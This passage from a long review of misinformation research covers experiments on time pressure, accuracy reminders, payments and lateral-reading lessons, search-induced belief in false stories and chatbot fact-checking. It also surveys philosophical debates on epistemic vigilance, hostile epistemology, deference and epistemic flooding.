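The right-hand column matters because a common argument is that overloaded people make mistakes by relying on shortcuts. The relevant experiments give this little support. In Bago's comparison of each person's two answers, and in Sultan's experiment, people favoured news that suited their politics by the same amount whether or not they had to hurry. Time pressure slightly weakened the effect of familiarity, another common cue, on how readily people called a headline true (by 0.17, from 1.50). If the argument were right, that effect should have grown. Hurried people may not have had time to recall whether they had seen the headline before.

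In the flooding experiments, every accurate post carried an expert's job title and every inaccurate one carried an irrelevant job title. If flooded participants had relied more on the titles, they would have become better at telling the posts apart, but they became worse. They may not have noticed the titles. Even so, the result is indirect evidence against the idea that people who receive too much information turn to signs of expertise.

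The effect of news outlets' names, the cue cited most often in the argument, remains untested. The headlines in Sultan's experiment showed their sources, and hurried participants may have used them, but the analysis didn't isolate their effect. Shevchenko and colleagues deliberately left sources out.

To test the full claim, an experiment would show one group 10 posts and another group 100, with the same share of false posts in both, and randomly assign trusted or unknown names to the posts. If the claim is right, the names will sway the group with 100 posts more, and the quality of the content will sway it less. If both groups get ten minutes, the people with 10 posts have a minute for each and the people with 100 have six seconds, the same limit that Sultan and colleagues set. This would imitate a busy feed fairly well, but it couldn't separate the effect of more information from the effect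 of less time per post. That would take a third group with 100 posts and 100 minutes, and few people would be willing to finish it.

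## From 2019: what happens when people get a reason, a skill or the time to check

The overload experiments made reading harder by cutting time or attention, or by adding posts. Other researchers have tried to make good judgement easier by giving people a reason to care whether a story was true, a method for checking it, or a moment to think. These remedies also test the persuasion models. If people misjudge news because they lack motivation or capacity, supplying it should improve their judgement, and the remedy that helps most is a clue to what they lacked.

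### A reminder to think about accuracy

People are willing to share many stories that they wouldn't call true if asked. Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues showed this in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, 2021). They gave about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some people whether each headline was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing it.

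People who judged accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, and headlines that suited their politics only 10 points more often than those that did not. When people decided whether they would share the headlines, the gap between true and false shrank to 6 points and the political gap grew to 19. One false headline claimed that police had arrested more than 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

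The researchers think that people mostly don't want to spread falsehoods, but forget to consider accuracy while they scroll. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, write this as a formula for how much a person wants to share a post:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C₂ + a₃β₃C₃ + …

F stands for whether the post is false, and each C for another feature, such as how funny it is. Each β is the weight the person gives to a feature. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to that feature and 0 if not, and only a few can be 1 at once.

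Suppose a woman gives a weight of 3 to not sharing falsehoods, 2 to political fit and 1 to humour. She sees a false story that is funny and suits her politics, but she can attend to only two of these features. If she attends to accuracy and politics, the story scores −3 + 2 = −1 and she doesn't share it. If she attends to politics and humour, it scores 2 + 1 = 3 and she shares it, although accuracy matters more to her than either.

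On this account, a reminder makes people more likely to consider accuracy without changing how much they value it. The usual reminder is to ask people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they start. In the *Nature* experiments, people who did this were less willing to share false headlines and about as willing to share true ones. The researchers also sent such a question in private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two partisan sites that often publish misleading stories. Hardly anyone replied, but the news sources these users shared over the next 24 hours were of higher quality on average.

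In a further experiment, participants rated the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it, and sharing of false headlines fell by about half. The researchers therefore attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to people believing the headline and 16% to people sharing it although they thought it was false. The 51% figure is probably too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say that they would share it.

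### How much a reminder does, and for whom

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a 2020 study that Pennycook also led, reported that a reminder nearly tripled sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with newer headlines. After 701 participants they found no effect (p = .67). Their plan then called for more participants, and with 1,583, sharing discernment was 1.4 times as high among people who had the reminder (p = .017). That is about half the original effect, and they did not correct for having tested twice, which makes a false positive more likely.

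The reminder also had a different effect in each study, making people more willing to share true headlines in the original and less willing to share false ones in the replication.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments that their group had run by 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished experiments, so the estimate isn't inflated by journals' tendency to publish successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309, while willingness to share true ones hardly changed (0.396 to 0.404). Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 10% drop in sharing false headlines and a 72% rise in sharing discernment, the gap between the two. Both percentages describe the same small change, and the second is large because people had barely distinguished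 between true and false headlines to begin with.

The reminder worked best on headlines that seemed implausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the reminder was .77, so people held back what they already found doubtful. The formula predicts this, because the reminder gives people no reason to hold back a story they believe. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, describes a 16-country study in which reminders didn't help where people were more inclined to believe misinformation. The same reasoning explains that result.

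Reminders also did more for people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, though they still helped those who got every question wrong. In eight of the experiments, the reminder had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

Critics argued that reminders about accuracy don't work on American conservatives. The two sides tested this together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which ran 70 analyses of 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Reminders improved what Republicans or conservatives were willing to share in all 70 analyses. The effect was significantly weaker for them than for Democrats or liberals in half of these, so the researchers still disagree about whether there is a real difference.

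People don't always share what they say they would. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two large trials of accuracy reminders shown as advertisements. On Facebook, a team at its owner, Meta, randomly assigned 33 million users to see either the reminders or ordinary advertisements. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first reminder reduced the number who shared any in the following hour by 2.6%. For every 1,000 who would otherwise have done so, about 974 still did. Over the full three weeks, with about one reminder a week, the team could detect no effect.

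On Twitter, the academic researchers showed people about three reminder ads a day, using 50 different videos so that users wouldn't learn to ignore them. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, sharing of such content fell by 3.7%. The estimated fall was 6.3% among those who saw at least one ad, and the effect didn't fade during the campaign. A fourth group, who had not shared such links recently, showed no improvement. Across all four groups, the reduction was under 1% and could have been due to chance.

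The effects are similar in size to those of other online advertising, and a platform could produce them very cheaply. But if inattention were the main reason people share false stories, three reminders a day should have had a larger effect. People on real platforms may believe many of the false stories they share, or most users may have scrolled past the advertisements.

### Paying people to be right

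Reminders mainly target what people share. They seem to do less for what people believe, perhaps because asking people about accuracy already makes them think about it. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 749 Americans rate how believable 20 claims were. A reminder beforehand widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports that the wording of the question changed how well people separated accurate from inaccurate items when they answered about sharing, but not when they answered about accuracy.

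Paying people is a more direct way to motivate them. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for judging 16 political headlines correctly. In the first experiment, they got 11.0 right on average, compared with 10.4 for people with no bonus. Their tendency to accept more headlines that suited their politics than headlines that didn't fell by 31%.

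Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People accepted 38% of these without a bonus and 52% with one. The money had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines, or in true ones that suited the reader. The bonus therefore mainly reduced doubt about true news, which Pfänder and Altay found to be a more common mistake than believing false news.

Participants who wanted the dollar may have given the answer they expected a fact-checker to give, whatever they believed. To address this, Rathje and colleagues replaced the money with a message that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms a person's reputation. Participants also expected to learn their scores at the end. They accepted 44% of true headlines from the other side, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among people with a bonus. This makes the explanation less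 likely, but someone who expects a score may also try to guess the official answer.

The experiments also show that other motives can work against accuracy. In one of them, some participants earned money for picking out stories that their own party would like, as a social media user might do to get likes. They became more willing to share news that suited their politics, whether true or false. Paying people for accuracy improved the quality of what they were willing to share in the first experiment, but not in the next two.

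People with a dollar at stake still got about five of 16 headlines wrong. More money might help a little, but it can't help people recall facts they never learned.

### Stopping to think of reasons

Another remedy is to have people pause and think. Bago's experiment showed that people believed fewer false headlines after reconsidering them. In 2020 the psychologist Lisa Fazio asked some of her 501 participants to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. They were less willing than the other participants to share false headlines.

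If thinking harder replaces heuristic processing with systematic processing, it should also weaken the influence of cues. One cue that people don't easily notice is how easily something comes to mind. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled 12 occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. They had more evidence, but they took the difficulty of recalling it as a sign that they weren't very assertive. A reader might likewise trust a headline because reasons to believe it come to mind easily.

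Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, tested this in two experiments with psychology students, registering their predictions in advance. They used three real and three fake headlines that other students had found about equally credible. In the first experiment, 128 students wrote either two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or why it might be false, and then rated its credibility from 1 to 9.

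Writing six reasons took longer and felt harder, but it made no difference to credibility (p = .62). Credibility did depend on which side the students had argued for, averaging 4.9 among those who had written reasons for believing the headlines and 3.7 among those who had written reasons against. In the other experiment, 135 students wrote only supporting reasons, and some had 20 seconds for each. Neither the number of reasons nor the time limit affected credibility, although the researchers had expected hurried students to rely more on how easy the task felt.

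The feeling of ease had no effect on people who had to think analytically, but familiarity still seemed to affect them. Students who thought they had seen the headlines before found them more credible (a correlation of .40), and this held in both the supporting and the opposing group.

The experiments are weaker evidence that thinking removed the effect of ease. Every student had to write reasons, so there was no group of casual readers to compare them with. Even two reasons felt difficult (6.8 out of 9, against 8.0 for six), and a cue based on ease can't have much effect if nothing feels easy. The students may also have felt that they should agree with the arguments they had just written.

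This effort didn't help the students tell the real headlines from the fake ones. The researchers had chosen headlines that were hard to tell apart, and nothing on the screen could show which were real. A student can think of many good reasons why a false story might be true, but needs information from elsewhere to learn whether it is.

### Fact-checkers leave the page

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, studied how experts get that information. They watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites.

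One task was to compare articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with more than 60,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples. Both have sober names and professional websites. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many of the historians thought the two were about equally reliable, and most students preferred the College.

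The students and historians mostly read vertically, which means that they stayed on the site, scrolled down and examined its layout, references, logo and web address. The fact-checkers read laterally. They spent a few seconds on the page and then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. They reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. The procedure is roughly this:

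1. Find the name of the person or organisation behind the page, and don't start on the article yet.
2. Open a new tab and search for that name, perhaps with a word such as "funding".
3. Look down the whole page of results before clicking on anything. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. The web addresses and short extracts often show which results come from the organisation itself and which come from independent sources.
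4. Read one or two independent accounts, such as a newspaper report or an encyclopedia entry, and follow the references if they matter.
5. Go back to the original page and read it with this in mind, or abandon it.

A reader can learn less about whether an organisation is honest from an hour on its attractive website than from a minute with a search engine, because the organisation controls everything on the site. In an invented example, 80% of honest organisations and 70% of disguised lobby groups have a professional website, and a reader starts out thinking either equally likely. Seeing a professional website should raise her confidence that the organisation is honest only from 50% to 53% (0.8 / 1.5). Now suppose that journalists have exposed 60% of the lobby groups and wrongly accused 2% of the honest organisations. Finding such a report should lower her confidence from 50% to about 3%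 (0.02 / 0.62), and finding none should raise it to 71% (0.98 / 1.38).

Lateral reading is itself a shortcut. The fact-checkers judged the articles largely by their sources' reputations and didn't assess the research on bullying. In Chaiken's terms, that looks like heuristic processing, although it takes some work and skill, as Kruglanski and Thompson would have expected. Historians, whose job involves weighing documents, did worse because they examined the articles themselves closely instead of looking into the sources.

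The sample of ten fact-checkers was small, and Wineburg and McGrew chose sites that suited the fact-checkers' method because their owners had something to hide. The method helps less with a false story from a usually reliable newspaper or an anonymous post that nobody has written about.

### Teaching people to check

The method is easy to explain, so several teams have tried to teach it. In 2021 Joel Breakstone, McGrew, Wineburg and colleagues reported adding short lessons on lateral reading to an online nutrition course. Before the lessons, 3 of the 87 students left a website to check it on at least one test question, and afterwards 67 did. The study had no comparison group, and students who have just had such lessons know what they are being tested on.

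Wineburg and colleagues published a larger trial in 2022, set in government classes across an urban school district. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons to 271 students, and the researchers compared them with 228 similar students in ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so differences between schools or teachers may explain some of the gain.

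Neither trial shows whether students check anything when nobody is grading them. Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, in which 5,387 people judged posts about science in a simulated social media feed. Some saw a pop-up advising them to look at other websites and go beyond the top search results, some earned money for correct answers, and some had both.

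Both the pop-up and the money led more people to use fact-checkers' techniques. The money improved accuracy overall, but the pop-up did so only when participants didn't know the source and so had more to learn by checking. The two together worked better than either alone, which fits Chaiken and Ledgerwood's view that careful thinking requires both motivation and capacity.

Guo and colleagues taught a different skill, which people can use without leaving the page. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims to find the persuasive techniques most common in false ones, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. Participants were taught to recognise these techniques and told that using one doesn't prove a claim is false. The training didn't significantly change the average gap between ratings of true and false claims, but it widened the gap by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims (plausible range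 0.03 to 0.80) and didn't make people more suspicious of true ones. Only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims mentioned a technique they had learned, compared with 1.3% without training, so most people either didn't use the lesson or didn't say so.

### Choosing what to ignore

Even a fast check takes time, and nobody can check everything. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2023), Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig conclude that people need to learn what not to read. They define critical ignoring as choosing what to ignore and where to direct limited attention. Schools usually teach students to read closely and engage with an argument. Kozyreva and colleagues think this helps people who spread falsehoods, because those people often want attention more than agreement.

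They recommend three habits. Self-nudging means arranging one's surroundings to see less unwanted material, for instance by turning off notifications. Lateral reading lets people decide quickly whether a page is worth their time. The third habit is not answering trolls, because replies reward them and spread their posts.

A man who scrolls through 240 posts in an hour has no time to check any of them. Suppose he instead dismisses 200 after a two-second glance at each, which takes about 7 minutes, and reads the other 40 at his usual pace, which takes 10. He then has 43 minutes left, enough for 14 three-minute checks. He reads less of his feed but has good grounds for more of what he believes.

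Choosing the 200 is difficult because he has only two seconds and must go by a name, a picture or a first impression, the same cues that people commonly blame when they explain fake news. But ignoring a post is less risky than disbelieving it, because he forms no view of it. The proposal combines separate findings on each of its three habits, and the trials of lateral reading don't show what happens to people who adopt all three.

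### When searching makes things worse

Search engines don't always return good information. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, published online in *Nature* in December 2023) reports five experiments on what happens when people look up a story. In one, about 3,000 Americans judged articles published within the previous 48 hours, and a panel of professional fact-checkers decided which were false or misleading. The researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before answering.

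Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe the false articles, a relative increase of 19%. In another experiment, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rejected a false article, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed one changed theirs to false or misleading. The effect also appeared with articles several months old, after fact-checkers had had time to respond.

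To find out why, the researchers recorded what some participants typed and which results they saw. The harm was concentrated among people who saw low-quality results. Some had searched for the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable news source, compared with 21% of other searches. An invented story often uses names or phrases that no reliable outlet has written about, so a search for them finds only pages that repeat the story. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void.

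These people were using the consistency shortcut. Their sufficiency threshold may have been high, and they tried to reach it, but the extra evidence came from the same place as the original. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so part of its effect was to make people more likely to believe stories in general. The evidence that it helped with true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent.

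These findings conflict less with those on lateral reading than they seem to. Fact-checkers look up the source and choose among the results, while Aslett's participants had no training and many searched for the claim. But the ordinary advice to "look it up" doesn't teach people how to search, and these results suggest that following it can leave them worse off than trusting their first impression.

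### Handing the check to a chatbot

Komendantova, Zobeidi and Yazdanpanah (2025) note in *Analyzing the use of fact-checking tools in disaster-risk reduction in Europe* that few people use fact-checking services. A chatbot could spare people the search by answering questions about any story at once. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's verdicts help people judge headlines, using an early version of ChatGPT far weaker than current systems. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about many of the true ones. Its verdicts didn't make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false, whereas fact-checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false, and false headlines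 more when it was unsure.

More capable chatbots make fewer such mistakes, but people may still learn little from them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged news items and discussed them with an AI system. They did about 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week they judged new items on their own about 15% worse than they had at the start. The study was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but there was no sign that the conversations taught people to judge news for themselves.

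Talking to a chatbot is also not clearly better than reading. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, links and a fixed text in India, Singapore and the United States. All three made people less willing to share false claims, by almost the same small amount (0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations). The results for discernment were less robust.

### What people were missing

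Most of the evidence points to a lack of capacity. Readers lacked knowledge about sources and a dependable way to get it more than they lacked time or good intentions. A reminder or a dollar can only help people use what they already know, and thinking longer about an ambiguous headline gave Tamayo's students no new information about it. The fact-checkers did better in less time because they knew where to look. Motivation still matters, since it prompts people to use a skill and makes them fairer to news from the other side.

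*Combating misinformation*, an experiment with 33,233 Americans, tested nine remedies in the same setting, including accuracy reminders and tips on how to read news. Many of them improved both what people believed and what they were willing to share, although they work in different ways. This counts against the idea that people lack only a reason, a skill or the time to check. They may go wrong for several reasons at once, in which case each remedy would fix only a few of their mistakes.

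## From 2021: philosophers on whether relying on shortcuts is a fault

Reminders, payments and lessons are all meant to change the reader, which makes sense if people who judge by cues are reasoning badly. But nobody can evaluate everything, so these people may be reasoning about as well as anyone could, and the problem may be the information that reaches them. Philosophers have debated this a good deal since about 2021, drawing on two older ideas from psychology, ecological rationality and epistemic vigilance.

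### When a simple rule is a good rule

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks people concede too much when they defend shortcuts in the usual way, as giving up some accuracy to save effort. In *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) argue that simple rules can be as accurate as methods that use more information and computation, and sometimes more accurate. A rule is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment, so the same rule can be sensible in one place and foolish in another.

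Under an older standard of rationality, people are rational if their preferences and beliefs fit together logically. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, applied this standard only to "small worlds", where people know everything that could happen and what would follow. In his view, even planning a picnic was too open-ended. The standard requires, among other things, that a person can say which of any two options they prefer. If the options are websites, the 10 that existed in 1992 make 45 pairs, and the more than a billion that existed by 2016 make roughly 6 × 10¹⁷. No person or computer could compare them all, so it's strange to fault readers for not doing so.

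An invented example shows how the value of a rule depends on the circumstances. A reader sees 100 posts with the logo of a newspaper she knows, and 80 of them are true. She could partially check each post by comparing it with what she already knows, which gives the right answer 65% of the time, for true and false posts alike. She does better if she skips the check and believes everything with the logo. Then forgers copy the logo and add 45 false posts. Now only 80 of the 145 posts are true, about 55%, so her own check is more accurate than trusting the logo.

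| Invented figures | Before the forgeries | After the forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Believing every post with the logo | 80% right | 55% right |
| Her own partial check | 65% right | 65% right |
| Chance that a post with the logo is true when her check says it is false | 68% | 40% |

The last row combines the two kinds of evidence. Before the forgeries, she wrongly rejects 28 of the 80 true posts (35%) and rightly rejects 13 of the 20 false ones (65%). So 28 of the 41 posts that fail her check are true, and she should still believe the newspaper when her check goes against it. After the forgeries, she should believe her check instead.

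The logo looks the same before and after the forgeries, so she can notice the change only by finding out later which posts were true. If she learns the truth about ten of them and gives up on the logo when six or fewer are true, she has about a 12% chance of giving it up needlessly before the forgeries and about a 27% chance of still relying on it after them. Most people probably never learn the truth about ten posts from one source. Ecological rationality explains why a rule works or fails, but the person using the rule may be unable to tell whether it is working.

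### Wary by default

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Their argument is partly evolutionary. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes benefit most from lying. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listening would no longer be worthwhile. Since people communicate all the time, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, developed the case against human gullibility in a 2020 book.

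On this account, vigilance is compatible with trust, though it is the opposite of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear of a collision, but they keep track, mostly unconsciously, of where others are heading, and they pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

Sperber and colleagues also object to Gilbert's view that people believe first and examine later. Gilbert's supporters accept that people become critical when circumstances call for it, but Sperber and colleagues ask how anyone could recognise those circumstances without already being a little vigilant. They also suggest that the students who learned Hopi words had no reason to care which statements were true, which fits what Hasson and colleagues found.

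The evolutionary argument shows at most that vigilance worked well enough in the conditions where it evolved. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers tell the truth largely because listeners are on their guard. In a small community, a liar loses influence once people notice the lies. That threat hardly applies to someone who runs dozens of anonymous websites, because they can abandon any one of them and carry on.

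In *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, the cognitive scientists Szegőfi and Heintz address this mismatch by arguing that societies have developed institutions that do some of the checking. In a careful newspaper, a reporter questions witnesses, an editor looks for inconsistencies and weak evidence, and an editor-in-chief decides whether to publish. If the newspaper has vetted 60 sources, its readers have to keep track of only the newspaper's reputation instead of all 60.

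Szegőfi and Heintz's main example is the 19th century, when cheaper papers and wider literacy changed the news. In England, circulation rose from 39 million copies in 1836 to 122 million in 1854, as taxes on newspapers fell. They argue that some papers then invested in reliability because readers wanted help with an overload the press had partly created. They accept that other papers did well without much checking. A reader who relies on one newspaper has more to lose if she picks the wrong one, or if somebody copies it.

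### Oliver and the fake experts

Quassim Cassam, a British philosopher, thinks people who believe false things are often to blame for it. He studies epistemic vices, which he defines as traits, attitudes and ways of thinking that get in the way of knowledge and for which we can reasonably hold people responsible. One of his examples is Oliver, who believes the US government secretly demolished the World Trade Center in 2001. Reputable studies have refuted this, so Cassam thinks Oliver should have known better, and calls him gullible, cynical and prejudiced.

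In his 2022 address *Hostile Epistemology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts that such vices exist but thinks people are too quick to use them as an explanation. He defines hostile epistemology as the study of how features of the environment exploit our cognitive vulnerabilities, and he is most interested in those that nobody can avoid. He had failed to investigate many things that week, including his children's new vitamins and the background of a doctor at a walk-in clinic. He wasn't being careless, because anyone who investigated all such things would have no time for anything else.

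Oliver has the same problem with experts. He needs them because they know things he doesn't, which is also why he can't test them himself. He could rely on an institution to vouch for them, but then he has to decide which institution to trust. If a fake one has convinced him it is genuine, and it tells him that the mainstream media lie, he will dismiss the studies that Cassam thinks should have persuaded him. Nguyen doesn't claim that this happened to Oliver, only that exploitation would explain his beliefs as well as bad character does.

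An environment can be hostile without anyone intending it. In Nguyen's example, junk food makers may have tried out recipes and kept whatever sold best, without setting out to exploit a weakness for sugar. A website that tests ten versions of each headline and keeps the one with the most clicks could drift towards falsehood in the same way.

Nguyen also argues that people need a rule for when to stop thinking, since they can't pursue every question to the end. This resembles Chaiken's sufficiency threshold, but Nguyen says more about what might trigger it. He suggests that people stop when they feel clarity, the sense that the pieces fit together. Somebody who makes up a conspiracy theory can design it to produce that feeling because, unlike an honest explanation, it doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen took the idea from his mother, who told him that fast food would always taste better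 than her cooking because its makers didn't have to care whether it was good for him.

The evidence for the role of clarity is thin. Nguyen points to people who accept conspiracy theories and institutions that adopt crude performance measures, both without much investigation. Both could have other causes, such as political loyalty or a manager's need for a number. He says his larger argument requires only that people have some stopping rule, because any such rule leaves a gap that others can exploit. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often such exploitation succeeds. In experiments by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, students were not detectably worse at spotting fake articles that carried a respected newspaper's name.

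Nguyen expects the contest between readers and manipulators to go on forever. When he buys alcohol, he assumes that the better the label looks, the worse the drink will be, because many new brands belong to marketing people. This rule made him miss an excellent local rye whiskey for years, because the distiller's sibling was an artist. If enough customers adopt the rule, marketers will start designing plain labels. He has seen something similar online, where viewers grew suspicious of slick videos and manipulators responded with videos that look as if they were filmed in a basement.

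The contest between readers and people who fake cues of credibility may never end, but readers can slow it by relying on cues that are hard to fake, such as a public archive of accurate reporting built up over years.

### Deferring as a way of reasoning

Cassam also thinks readers should engage with dubious claims, because anyone who refuses to answer a challenge loses the right to be confident. If the subject is too technical, he thinks they should work out which experts to believe.

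Neil Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, replies that this would make most people lose more knowledge than it preserved. He gives the example of a book by Rex Fleming, who denies that carbon dioxide affects global warming. Fleming has a doctorate in atmospheric science and has published in reputable journals. Levy, a philosopher who had followed climate science for more than a decade, was sure that Fleming was wrong but couldn't understand his argument, let alone refute it. He thought he might have to start with a school mathematics textbook and would then need hundreds of hours with the technical literature. Most climate scientists don't work on the relevant physics either, and Levy expects them to ignore the book and trust that a specialist will answer it if it matters.

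The invented figures show why a reader can reason well by ignoring her own check. If that check is weak and the cue is strong, she should side with the cue when the two conflict. A layperson's check of a physics argument is probably much less than 65% accurate, and the agreement of nearly all climate scientists is a much better cue than a logo.

Even people with relevant training make mistakes just outside their own field. In 2019 the writer Naomi Wolf learned during a radio interview that she had misunderstood the words "death recorded" in 19th-century court records. She thought they meant an execution, but they meant a death sentence that was not carried out. Her book grew out of an Oxford doctorate, and a prominent human rights lawyer had made the same mistake.

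Levy once believed that shortcuts cause bad beliefs because they fall short of reasoning. He changed his mind during the pandemic lockdowns and now holds that deferring to others is reasoning. If a doctor or most scientists believe a claim, that is evidence for it, which Levy calls higher-order evidence. He compares people with bad beliefs to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

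Levy goes further than Gigerenzer. If the reader in the example keeps trusting the logo after the forgeries, Gigerenzer would fault her rule because it no longer fits its environment. Levy would say she may still be responding correctly to misleading evidence, as long as she has no reason to suspect a forgery.

Other philosophers have suggested that laypeople can recognise real experts by their qualifications, track record, skill in argument, honesty and agreement with their colleagues. Levy thinks manipulators have learned to imitate these signs, and he calls the result epistemic pollution. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format of reports by the United Nations panel, the IPCC. The publisher Elsevier produced promotional material for drug companies that looked like scientific journals. Even Naomi Oreskes,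 who co-wrote a history of such campaigns, admits that in the early 1990s she taught students "both sides" of a debate about acid rain, using arguments that other scientists had already refuted.

Pollution also damages honest sources. The real newspaper in the example is as accurate as before, but a reader who can't tell its posts from the copies should now give a post with its logo only a 55% chance of being true. People who learn that some journals are fake likewise have reason to trust other journals less, and Levy doesn't think we can blame them for doing so.

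Several findings fit Levy's view. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did well because they looked into reputations rather than the research itself. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, participants who searched for information about false stories became more likely to believe them. However, Levy also observes that people give more weight to those who share their values, and he treats this as rational. Shared politics may be a sign that somebody won't deceive you, but it is very weak evidence that they understand vaccines. A person who takes political agreement for medical knowledge has made a mistake, and this can happen without anyone tampering with the cues people rely on.

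### Leila's feed

An environment can be bad because it contains too much information, even if none of it is fake. The philosophical term "epistemic flooding" dates from 2023 and describes environments that routinely confront people with more information than they can diligently process. A single busy afternoon doesn't count, nor does background chatter in a café, which people can easily ignore.

The standard example is Leila, an imagined woman who scrolls through her feeds on three social media platforms for half an hour after waking up and half an hour before going to sleep. She isn't interested in the presidential election, but her friends post the result so often that she learns who won. In another version of the story, her friends post headlines against vaccines. Leila barely looks at them, but she comes to believe that she shouldn't have the Covid-19 vaccine. The argument is that if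 she did nothing wrong in the election case, she did nothing wrong in the vaccine case, because she behaved the same way in both.

That last step is doubtful, because the two beliefs have different consequences. It hardly matters if Leila is wrong about an election that doesn't interest her, but once she has to decide about a vaccine, she has a reason to want more confidence than scrolling can give her. We can excuse her for picking up the belief and still think she should look into it before acting on it.

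The concept's defenders argue that flooding harms people by leaving them with less control over what they believe, and that it can also make their beliefs worse. The cake shop objection is that Leila keeps her control because she is still free to check any post she likes, just as a customer who can't eat every cake is still free to choose one. The reply is that people don't gain weight by looking at cakes, but headlines can affect people who only see them.

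The strength of this reply depends on how a glance at a headline affects the mind. If people believe first and examine later, as in Gilbert's Spinozan model, Leila is taking in beliefs all the time. Later experiments have narrowed that model considerably. On a weaker version of the reply, headlines leave automatic associations, such as a vague unease about vaccines, which can influence behaviour without being beliefs.

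Familiarity may support the reply better than either theory. It had the strongest effect in the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled, and Leila's friends post the same claims repeatedly. But whether Leila remembers seeing a claim is only a modest guide to what she would end up thinking. Participants in the flooding experiments became less discerning but no more credulous overall. Leila might end up unsure about the vaccine rather than convinced that it is dangerous, though her doubt could be enough to make her put it off.

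The claim about control is weaker when all the information is accurate. Leila would still pick up beliefs without deciding to, but they would be true, and she could use the time she saved to check whatever mattered most to her.

### Where blame still fits

Levy and Nguyen show that many false beliefs are not the reader's fault. This doesn't mean that readers are never at fault, and some of the experiments support Cassam's view.

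In the data pooled by Sultan and colleagues, more analytic people were much better at telling true headlines from false ones. Levy could answer that they had already learned to trust better sources. He offers a similar explanation for a finding by the philosopher Mark Alfano and a colleague that people with more epistemic humility were less likely to accept conspiracy theories. Levy suspects the study's questionnaire mostly measured whether people knew which answers educated liberals approve of.

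That kind of answer doesn't work for the experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people believed fewer false headlines when they reconsidered them. The participants had learned nothing new about the sources in between, so some of their mistakes came from too little thought. But the researchers had made them rush the first time, and people who are forced to hurry aren't necessarily lazy.

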